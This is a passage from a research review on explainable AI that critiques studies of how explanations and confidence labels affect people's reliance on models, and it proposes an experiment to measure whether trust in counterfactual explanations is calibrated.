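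- For 20 houses, participants saw ten features, the model's estimate and any explanation, and estimated the true price.
- For another 20, they saw only the features, and estimated both the true price and the model's output.
- For the last 30, they saw only the features, and chose whether they or the model would estimate the price. Half of these houses had three features hidden.

Compared with participants who saw no explanation, those who saw intervals made significantly smaller errors in the first part and delegated to the model significantly more often in the last part. Neither point counterfactuals nor feature importance had either effect. In the second part, no group was significantly better than another at predicting the model's output. The increase in delegation disappeared when features were hidden, because every group then chose the model most of the time.

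In the first part of Röber and colleagues' study, intervals reduced errors by 0.164 on the study's transformed scale compared with no explanation, and points reduced them by 0.123. The effect of intervals was significant and the effect of points narrowly missed significance (p = 0.079), but the explanation types did not differ significantly from one another. The study's conclusion that intervals are clearly superior to the other explanations therefore goes further than its results. VanNostrand and colleagues' loan experiment, which found a large difference, is stronger evidence for regions over points.

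Röber and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one type of explanation, although the paper's abstract describes the design as within-subjects, meaning that each person experiences every condition. Only the three parts, and the hidden and visible features, varied within a person. The study therefore compares explanations between groups of about 59 people, and differences in people's skill or willingness to delegate could easily hide a moderate effect.

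The extra delegation was probably worthwhile, because participants tended to make larger errors when they estimated prices themselves than when they left the estimate to the model. The model accounted for 77% of the variation in the prices of held-back houses, so its typical error was about half the standard deviation of those prices. People who can't match that accuracy do better to delegate, and the group without explanations may have delegated too little.

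However, participants chose which houses to estimate themselves, and those houses may have been harder or easier than the ones they delegated. A fairer test would compare each person's estimate with the model's estimate for the same house.

The extra delegation doesn't show that intervals made people better judges of the model, even if it improved their results. By the last part, every group had seen the model's estimates and the true prices for 40 houses, so they all had similar evidence about its accuracy. The interval group delegated more but was no better at predicting what the model would do. Intervals might have raised delegation just as much if the model had been poor. Röber and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to vary the model's accuracy to find out whether the trust was warranted.

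### A model that was usually wrong

A much smaller clinical study used a model that gave mostly bad advice. In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023), seven therapists and ten laypeople watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth. They assessed how far each patient could move and whether the patient compensated with other body parts, such as by leaning. They then saw the model's assessment and could change their own.

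Each participant made eight decisions with a chart of the three most important features, and another eight with the same chart plus written counterfactuals. One counterfactual gave the shoulder and elbow measurements that would have changed the assessment from a full range of motion to a limited one. Lee and Chew chose each set of eight cases so that the model was right in three and wrong in five.

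The 21% that the abstract reports as a reduction in overreliance is the net increase in correct decisions, 29 out of 136. Readers can also use the paper's counts to calculate separate figures for right and wrong outputs.

| Change when counterfactuals were added | Therapists | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong outputs | 11 fewer of 35 (−31 points) | 28 fewer of 50 (−56 points) |
| Followed right outputs | 6 fewer of 21 (−29 points) | 4 fewer of 30 (−13 points) |

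The laypeople became more selective. The therapists followed the model less often, by almost the same amount whether it was right or wrong, which looks more like general scepticism than an ability to spot mistakes. Their decisions improved because the model was usually wrong.

If w is the fall in following wrong outputs, r is the fall in following right ones, and the model is right with probability p, then

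change in accuracy = (1 − p)w − pr

With these figures, counterfactuals help therapists only if the model is right less than about 52% of the time. For laypeople the limit is about 81%. In testing, the model had F1 scores of 0.93 for range of motion and 0.79 for compensation, so it would probably be right much more often in normal use than in the experiment. The same scepticism could then make therapists' decisions worse. These limits are rough because there were so few participants.

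The counts may also exaggerate the effect, because they include cases in which participants had already made the same mistake as the model. Lee and Chew compared people's final assessments with the ones they had made alone. After wrong outputs, laypeople's F1 score fell by 18.0 points with the chart and 14.0 with counterfactuals, while therapists' fell by 8.6 and 2.8. By this measure, counterfactuals reduced the drop by only 4 points for laypeople and about 6 for therapists. Laypeople's initial assessments may have been better in the counterfactual condition, which would explain why the difference in counts is much larger.

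Participants reported less trust with counterfactuals (45 out of 100, compared with 74). The lower rating was closer to the model's accuracy of 37.5%, but participants also found the version with counterfactuals more frustrating and less useful. Trust in a bad model can move closer to its accuracy just because the explanation is confusing.

### More reliance in one study and less in the other

Counterfactuals increased reliance on the model in the house-price study and reduced it in the clinical study. Both changes probably helped participants, since the house-price model usually made smaller errors than they did and the clinical model was usually wrong. But neither study tested the same explanations with both a good and a bad model, so neither shows that people adjusted their reliance to the model's quality.

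Röber and colleagues compared showing intervals with showing no explanation, while Lee and Chew added counterfactuals to an explanation people already had. Decisions took 18 seconds longer with the counterfactuals, so participants may have become more cautious simply because they had more to read.

In their own experiment, Cau and Spano asked 288 people to decide on eight loan applications with help from a model that was right about half of them. People found counterfactuals harder to understand than other explanations, but counterfactuals improved their decisions overall and made them rely more on the model when it was right. This is better evidence that counterfactuals can make reliance more selective, at least for people deciding on someone else's loan.

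Other explanations have increased reliance on both correct and incorrect outputs. The trade publication DHInsights describes a study of AI diagnosis in which explanations written by a language model improved laypeople's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI's diagnosis was correct. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with these explanations and by 14.6% with the diagnosis alone.

An explanation is more likely to prevent overreliance if people can use it to check the answer. In one experiment in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), an AI system sometimes gave a route that passed through a wall. People followed the wrong answer less often when the explanation highlighted where the route crossed the wall. The experiment had only 31 participants, but the result is plausible because anyone can see that a route can't go through a wall.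 Counterfactuals rarely allow such a check. For example, a therapist who learns which shoulder angle would have changed the model's assessment still has to judge whether the assessment fits the patient.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tests a system that chooses explanations based on how much users say they trust it. Users who reported low trust saw explanations supporting the advice, which reduced underreliance. Users who rated their trust at about 8 out of 10 or higher saw counter-explanations, which reduced overreliance in almost all settings.

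### The model's confidence score

People often decide whether to follow a model based on its confidence score. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed the decisions of 242 people from two experiments, one on loans and one on job applicants. Some had seen local explanations, which showed how each feature affected the model's prediction for that case, and others "model-centric" explanations, such as general rules.

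When the model was right, a high confidence score multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.8, and a local explanation multiplied them by about 1.5. For people who saw model-centric explanations, the effect of the confidence score corresponds to an increase from about 49% correct with a low score to 73% with a high one.

But when the model is right, a correct decision is one that agrees with it, so the result shows that confident outputs and local explanations made people more likely to follow the model. To show that they also made people better at judging when to follow it, researchers would need to find no similar increase in agreement when the model was confidently wrong.

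The analysis of wrong outputs covered only those with low confidence. Local explanations reduced overreliance among people who don't particularly enjoy effortful thinking, but increased it among those who do. This result is best treated as a hypothesis, because it comes from just 133 decisions, with a p-value of 0.041, and the percentages in the paper's text don't match its regression table.

To test the effect of misleading confidence, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After answering alone, participants saw advice from a simulated AI system that was right half the time, with a label of high, medium or low confidence. The researchers called the label "calibrated" when confident advice was right or unconfident advice was wrong, and "miscalibrated" when confident advice was wrong or unconfident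 advice was right.

| | Calibrated labels | Miscalibrated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in accuracy after advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |

Automation bias measures how likely people are to abandon a right answer after wrong advice, compared with keeping it. Conservatism bias measures how likely they are to keep a wrong answer after right advice, compared with correcting it. The conservatism value of 6.29 means that people who received correct but unconfident advice mostly kept their wrong answers.

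Fregosi and colleagues apply the term "calibrated" to single answers, but even a well-calibrated system will sometimes be confidently wrong. Their experiment tested how people respond when a system's confidence leads them towards or away from the right answer, which is closer to a test of discrimination than of calibration.

The results also don't show that participants could tell which labels were misleading. People who follow confident advice and ignore unconfident advice will do well when the confident advice is right and the unconfident advice is wrong, and badly when the reverse is true. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants sensed the mismatch, because they rated the advice slightly more useful when the labels were calibrated (2.21 compared with 2.09 on a four-point scale). But the difference is small, and the two conditions used different puzzles. The stronger finding is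 that people act on a confidence label without knowing whether it is reliable.

### People's confidence in themselves

People who think well of a model may still reject its good advice because they overrate their own answers. A study by He and colleagues tested for this in 249 people, who answered multiple-choice questions about short arguments with advice that was right two-thirds of the time. After six questions, participants estimated how many of their final answers were correct. The table compares people whose estimates were too low, accurate or too high.

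| | Too low | Accurate | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

People who overestimated their score switched less often and accepted less of the good advice. He et al. conclude that overconfidence leads to underreliance. This is plausible and matches a pattern in the house-price study, where men made larger errors than women but delegated less.

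However, the researchers formed the groups using the same six answers that they then used to measure reliance. Anyone who rejected good advice got a lower score, and so was more likely to have overestimated it. Underreliance could therefore have caused the apparent overconfidence.

The last row of the table shows that this group also had the lowest relative self-reliance, which fits poorly with the idea that these people were overconfident. Overconfident people should be especially likely to stick to a right answer when the advice is wrong. The figures are what we would expect if the group was mostly people who had done badly, whatever the reason.

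He and colleagues also gave about half of the participants a tutorial that showed them their mistakes on four more questions. On the next six questions, those who had overestimated their scores improved from 46% to 51% accuracy, while those who had underestimated them fell from 73% to 55%. The researchers suggest that the tutorial made the second group think they were better than the AI system. But regression to the mean would produce the same pattern without a tutorial.

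The improvement in self-assessment has the same problem. The average error in people's estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14, but the analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right. When the researchers compared all participants on the second set, the tutorial had no significant effect, by their threshold, on accuracy or reliance. Highlighting the phrases that most influenced the AI system had no significant effect either.

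A better test would take only the participants who received no tutorial, use their first six answers to identify who was overconfident, and use their next six to measure reliance. The study collected the data for this. If the test also linked overconfidence to low reliance, it would show that low reliance can't be read as low trust, because the three groups in the table did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the system.

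### Acting on a counterfactual

A rejected applicant has to decide what to change before applying again, rather than whether to accept a model's advice. How people use an explanation therefore matters more than whether they agree with the model. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, tested this in three experiments in which participants played career counsellors helping students who had been refused an internship.

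Each student had between zero and five stars in each of four skills, and a course in a skill added one star. Participants chose up to four courses from a timetable covering three semesters. They earned a bonus if the student's next application succeeded, and a larger one if the student could apply sooner. The explanation of the refusal was either a counterfactual or a list of the skills that had counted most in the decision, like the reason codes that credit-scoring companies use.

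The timetable was the important part of the design because neither the classifier nor the explanations accounted for it. In some cases, the courses the explanation pointed to took two semesters. In others they took three, although a different combination would have worked in two.

In the first experiment, counterfactuals and reason codes led to similar acceptance rates. Upadhyay and colleagues had expected counterfactuals to do better because they name a specific set of changes that works. When the timetable made those changes slow, people who saw counterfactuals chose slower plans than people who saw reason codes. Most participants wrote that they focused on getting the student accepted when they had counterfactuals, but more often also considered speed when they had reason codes.

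Every counterfactual was true, but it showed only one of the seven sets of improvements that would have led the classifier to accept the student. Participants who followed the counterfactual too closely behaved as if it were the only option, though the experiment didn't measure how sure they were of this.

Showing two counterfactuals instead of one raised the acceptance rate above that of reason codes, but the plans were still slower when the timetable conflicted with the explanation. Adding the size of each skill's influence to the reason codes made no significant difference. Reason codes were often more useful to a student who needed to reapply quickly, but participants liked them least in all three experiments.

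## Designing a test of calibrated trust in explanations

The usual questionnaires about explanations record users' overall impressions rather than beliefs that a researcher could check. Most attempts to compare computed measures of explanation quality with users' opinions do the same.

### What the standard questionnaires ask

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) contains two questionnaires that many later studies have used. Each has eight statements, which people rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). One measures satisfaction with an explanation, defined as how far users feel that they understand the system. For example, users rate how strongly they agree that the explanation is satisfying, seems complete and has enough detail. The other measures trust in the system, with statements such as "I am wary of the [tool]", which is scored in reverse.

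A person who understands a counterfactual well should get a fairly low satisfaction score. One statement Warren and colleagues gave participants was that the explanation showed how accurate the app was. A counterfactual about one drinker doesn't show this, so the right response was to disagree, but only participants who strongly agreed could get the highest satisfaction score.

The trust questionnaire has a similar problem. One of its statements is that the user can count on the tool "to be correct all the time", and a well-informed user of a tool that is right 80% of the time should disagree. Other statements are about the tool's speed and whether the user likes making decisions with it. Two people could therefore get the same total, one because the tool is accurate and the other because it is fast and pleasant to use.

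Hoffman and colleagues did little to test their scales for explanation satisfaction and trust. Thirty-five people at a research meeting judged whether each satisfaction item was essential, useful or unnecessary. Eight volunteers then used the satisfaction scale to rate explanations of things like cruise control. Good explanations received an average total of 42.75, and bad ones 30. The maximum for eight items is 40, so either the volunteers used a longer version or the first figure is wrong. Hoffman and colleagues did not test the trust scale, but inferred from its overlap with older scales that it was reliable.

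In *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2024), Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues later tested the trust scale on 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched a video of a chatbot and a video of a self-driving car, with one system working well and the other badly. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one said the sky was brown. The average trust rating was 3.55 out of 5 for the good chatbot and 1.73 for the bad one. For the cars, the averages were 3.14 and 1.65.

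The scale clearly distinguishes a working system from a broken one. But the good car got a lower rating than the good chatbot, although neither made a mistake in its video. People may have been too suspicious of the car, or they may have sensibly wanted more evidence before trusting a machine that could kill someone. The scale can't distinguish these possibilities because no accuracy rate corresponds to a rating of 3.14.

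### Trust for the right reasons

Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, objects that researchers usually count an increase in trust as a success without knowing whether the model is trustworthy. He also points out that a questionnaire records only what people say about their trust. To demonstrate trust, people need a chance to rely on the model, with something to lose if it fails.

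*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasovic and colleagues, 2021) calls trust "warranted" when the model's trustworthiness causes it. If a doctor trusts a diagnostic tool because of its attractive screen, that trust is unwarranted, even if the tool is excellent. The paper also argues that people trust a model to do something in particular, called a "contract". An applicant might trust the loan model to treat men and women equally but not to predict who will repay.

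One proposed test of whether trust is warranted is to measure it, make the model better or worse, and measure it again. The size of the change shows how much of the trust depends on the model's quality. This is a good way to expose the effect of an attractive interface, but it doesn't show whether trust is calibrated. Suppose researchers reduce a model's accuracy from 80% to 50%, and users' estimates of its accuracy fall from 100% to 70%. The estimates fell by the same 30 points as the accuracy, but they were 20 points too high both times.

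Miller describes three experimental designs that vary trustworthiness. In one, people try a better and a worse model and then choose which to rely on for new tasks, without seeing either model's answers. In another, they try one model and choose between relying on it and doing the task themselves. The third design, from Schmidt and Biessmann, uses a single model and includes cases that it gets right and cases that it gets wrong. Its trust score is

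trust = I(person's answers; model's answers) / I(person's answers; true answers)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one set of answers reveals about another. A score above 1 is supposed to mean too much trust. But suppose there are two equally common answers, and someone who knows nothing about the subject copies a model that is right 80% of the time for each. The top of the fraction is 1 bit and the bottom is 0.28, so the score is 3.6. Copying the model was the best this person could do, but the formula treats it as severe overtrust.

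### Why keep the questionnaires

Questionnaires are still worth including because behaviour doesn't measure attitudes directly. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) argues that studies may disagree about whether transparency increases trust partly because some measure trust and others measure reliance. Miller also wants to measure both, since nobody should aim for an explanation that makes people rely more on a system they say they distrust. Established questionnaires make it easier to compare studies, and researchers who write their own questions rarely check how well the questions work.

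Scharowski and colleagues recommend measuring distrust separately, which the Hoffman trust scale can't do. An older questionnaire fitted their data better when treated as two scales, one for trust and one for distrust, but they acknowledge that the negative wording of the distrust items may have caused the split. Newen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.6 between trust and distrust. Correcting for the unreliability of their two scales gives about −0.85, so the two attitudes may be closer to opposites than the uncorrected figure suggests. Asking people for a probability avoids the need for a separate distrust scale, since someone who gives a claim a 10% chance of being true has already expressed strong distrust of it.

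### Computed measures and users' ratings

Another option is to compute an explanation's quality without asking people. Liedeker and colleagues tested this by comparing seven computed measures of counterfactuals with people's ratings. The measures included the number of features changed, the distance from the original case and the distance from real cases in the training data. Each participant rated 12 counterfactuals, four from each of three datasets (mushrooms, obesity and heart disease). They judged whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The researchers combined these five ratings into one quality score. On average, about 24 people rated each counterfactual.

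Across all 85 explanations, this score correlated significantly with only one measure, the "trust score" (0.31). The trust score compares how close the counterfactual is to training cases of its predicted class and to those of the nearest other class, so it doesn't measure people's trust. The other six correlations were all between −0.1 and 0.1.

The results also differed between datasets. For mushrooms, four measures correlated negatively with some ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, three measures correlated positively with several ratings (0.37 to 0.52), and for heart disease no correlation was significant. Combining the measures in statistical models didn't help much, since even the best type of model usually predicted the ratings of new explanations worse than guessing the average would.

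Liedeker and colleagues conclude from the mushroom results that people preferred fewer and smaller changes, but the opposite may be true. On their rating scale, 1 was the most favourable answer, and they don't mention reversing it. If they used the ratings as collected, a negative correlation with the number of changes means that people preferred *more* changes. The main finding, that the measures are a poor substitute for users' ratings, doesn't depend on this. But each dataset had only 25 to 30 explanations, enough to detect correlations of about 0.5 or more, so the study could easily have missed weaker ones.

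Even a computed measure that matched the ratings perfectly would only predict people's opinions. A single underlying factor accounted for 74% of the variation in the five ratings, so whether people thought the prediction was accurate was closely tied to whether they liked the explanation. The researchers could have scored the accuracy judgments as right or wrong, because the datasets contain the true classes, but they treated them as another opinion rating.

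### Four claims about each explanation

The test proposed below combines parts of these and earlier studies. It relies on researchers being able to query the model as often as they like, which lets them check any claim about its behaviour.

Participants first see some of the model's decisions, so that they have something to base their judgments on. They then read a series of explanations, such as applicant A's, and give the probability, from 0% to 100%, that each of these claims is true:

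1. With an income of $40,000, the model would have approved this applicant.
2. The same change would get a particular similar applicant approved.
3. The same change would work for every refused applicant in the test data who earns less than $40,000.
4. The model's original prediction about this applicant is true.

These questions are new, so they would need a pilot study to check that people understand them. But they don't need the kind of validation that a trust questionnaire does, because they aren't meant to measure a hidden attitude. Suppose the results for the first three claims are as follows.

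| Claim | Average confidence | Share of claims that are true | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change works for this applicant | 90% | 95% | −5 points |
| It works for a similar applicant | 85% | 70% | +15 points |
| It works for the whole group | 80% | 40% | +40 points |

Participants trust the explanation slightly too little as a statement about one person and far too much as a general rule. A single trust rating of 4 out of 5 would have hidden both errors. Averaging the three percentages would also be misleading, because an average of 85%, compared with 68% of claims being true, looks like moderate overconfidence in every claim. A developer might then warn people not to rely on the explanations at all, which could make them doubt the one claim they already trust too little. The separate figures instead suggest a warning about applying the explanation to other applicants.

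A person's answers can also contradict each other. If the similar applicant in claim 2 belongs to the group in claim 3, a person should be no more confident that the change works for the whole group than that it works for that applicant. Researchers can check this without querying the model. The averages in the table pass this check, so people can be consistent and still badly overconfident.

Claim 4 is harder to score because it concerns the world, and a bank doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Researchers could use past borrowers whose repayments are on record, including some whom the model would refuse, or switch to a subject like mushrooms, where the truth is known for every case. They also need a comparison group that sees the predictions without explanations. A counterfactual gives no evidence about whether a prediction is true, so if it makes people more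 confident in claim 4, they have misread it, though their confidence might still end up closer to the model's accuracy by chance.

### Invalid explanations and "cannot tell"

If every explanation were valid, a participant who believed all of them would get a perfect score on claim 1. Some explanations should be false, for example by giving an income at which the model would still refuse the applicant. Xuan and colleagues describe two precedents. Eiband and colleagues showed people "placebic" explanations that contained no useful information, and Lakkaraju and Bastani produced explanations that disguised a model's unfairness. Participants need a fair chance of spotting the false explanations, so the decisions they see at the start should include evidence against those explanations, such as a similar applicant whom the model refused with an income above the one given.

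The share of false explanations affects the results. Suppose a quarter of the explanations in the test are false, and average confidence in claim 1 is 91% for the valid ones and 71% for the false ones. The overall average is 86%, and only 75% of the claims are true, so people look overconfident by 11 points. But if the tool that produces the explanations fails only 5% of the time in normal use, the averages should be weighted accordingly:

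0.95 × 91% + 0.05 × 71% = 90%

This is 5 points below the 95% of claims that would be true, as in the table. The same answers show overconfidence in an artificial test and slight underconfidence in normal use. Researchers can include many false explanations to see whether people notice them, then reweight the results to estimate calibration. This only works if the extra false explanations don't make people more suspicious of every explanation, so some participants should take a version with the normal rate of false explanations.

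For claims 1 to 3, participants should also say whether the explanation shows that the claim is true, shows that it is false, or leaves it open ("cannot tell"). The third answer adapts Xuan and colleagues' "cannot infer" option, but people who choose it must still give a probability, so the researcher can separate not knowing from recognising that the explanation doesn't settle the question. Someone might correctly say that A's explanation leaves claim 3 open and still give the claim an 80% chance. That person has understood the explanation but misjudged the model. To prevent people from scoring well by always choosing "cannot tell", some explanations should settle the general claim, for instance by stating a rule that the researchers have checked for the whole group.

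### Which cases, and how many

The applications should be a random sample of those the model receives in practice. Jacovi and colleagues likewise argue that a good test result justifies trust in a model only if the test cases resemble the ones people will face later. Researchers can add more cases near the decision boundary, but should report the results for these separately.

They also have to decide in advance what counts as a similar applicant and tell participants. One option is to pick at random from the ten nearest refused applicants, using the same distance function as the explanation method. For claim 3, the group should be a finite list of real applications, so that a computer can check every one. The group's size also matters, because a change that worked for each applicant with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, would work for everyone in a group of 20 only 36%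 of the time. People who don't realise how quickly this probability falls as the group grows will look overconfident about claim 3 even if they are well calibrated about claim 2.

The number of different explanations matters as much as the number of people. If 40% of the general claims in a sample of 40 explanations are true, the margin of error is about 15 points, however many participants read them. That sample is large enough to establish a gap of 40 points but not one of 10. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 370 explanations. Since a computer works out the right answers, each participant can have a different random selection of perhaps 20 explanations with little extra work. Claims about overlapping groups aren't independent, however, so the real margins will be somewhat wider.

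Twenty explanations are too few to measure how well one person's confidence separates true claims from false ones, so the results would mostly describe groups. The test should also use at least two models, one whose explanations generalise well and one whose don't. Participants who were 80% sure of the general claim for every model would look perfectly calibrated on a model for which it was true 80% of the time. Only their results on the other model, where the claim was true less often, would show that they weren't responding to the evidence.

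### Payment and feedback

Miller argues that a bonus can provide the risk that trust requires, but warns against drawing conclusions about high-stakes decisions from small payments. Ventura and colleagues gave a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants. A contest like this can encourage gambling, because someone who expects an average score may have a better chance of winning with extreme answers. It would be safer to pay each person a guaranteed basic fee plus a bonus that decreases with the squared error of one randomly chosen answer. The instructions can simply tell people that they will earn the most, on average, by reporting what they really think.

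Participants shouldn't learn the right answers during the main part of the test, because a rejected applicant doesn't get them either. A second round with feedback could show whether miscalibration is easy to correct. That round would be more relevant to loan officers, who might see hundreds of decisions a year. Hoffman and colleagues similarly recommend measuring trust repeatedly rather than once at the end.

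### Experts and lay people

Liedeker and colleagues recruited participants online and caution that the results may not apply to experts. But expertise doesn't guarantee calibrated trust. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists developed unwarranted trust despite having some understanding of the mathematics.

The four claims also call for different kinds of expertise. A machine-learning engineer should know that a counterfactual for one applicant may fail for another, but may not know which applicants are likely to repay their loans. An experienced loan officer might judge claim 4 well but assume that the model applies the same rules as the bank's staff. Researchers should therefore recruit the two groups separately and give some people in each group the test without explanations. Otherwise they can't tell whether a loan officer's good answers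 came from the explanations or from experience.

### Whether the questions change the answers

A serious objection to this test is that it may change the beliefs it is meant to measure. An applicant who reads "with an income of $40,000 the loan would have been approved" may never think about other applicants. Asking whether the change would work for all of them suggests that it might not. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, raise the related concern that experiments implicitly require users to explain the system to themselves. If the questions make people more careful, the 40-point gap in the example underestimates their overconfidence in ordinary life.

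The questions could also have the opposite effect. Someone who has never considered the general rule has no confidence in it. If a researcher asks them for a probability, they may make up a high one, and the test will record overconfidence in a belief that would never have affected what they did.

People can notice a limitation without becoming less trusting. Ventura and colleagues told some participants about the effect of small distortions. Those participants registered the information, judging by a check on which they averaged 3.99 and everyone else averaged 3.40, but their trust did not fall. Reading about a limitation is different from having to work one out, though, so researchers should measure the effect of the questions directly.

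A test can give a random half of the participants a practical decision before the questions, and the other half the same decision afterwards. Suppose they earn £1 if a similar applicant gets the loan. They can reuse the change from the first applicant's explanation, or pay 20p for a change that the researchers have checked for the new applicant. In the example, reusing the change works 70% of the time and earns 70p on average, while paying for the checked change always earns 80p. Someone who is 85% sure that the reused change will work expects 85p from it, so they choose it and lose 10p on average through overconfidence.

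Some people will pay for the check because they dislike risk, but random assignment should make them equally common in both halves. If people pay more often after answering the questions, the questions have made them more cautious. This would complicate the measurement, but the bank could then reduce overconfidence cheaply by printing the same questions in its refusal letters.
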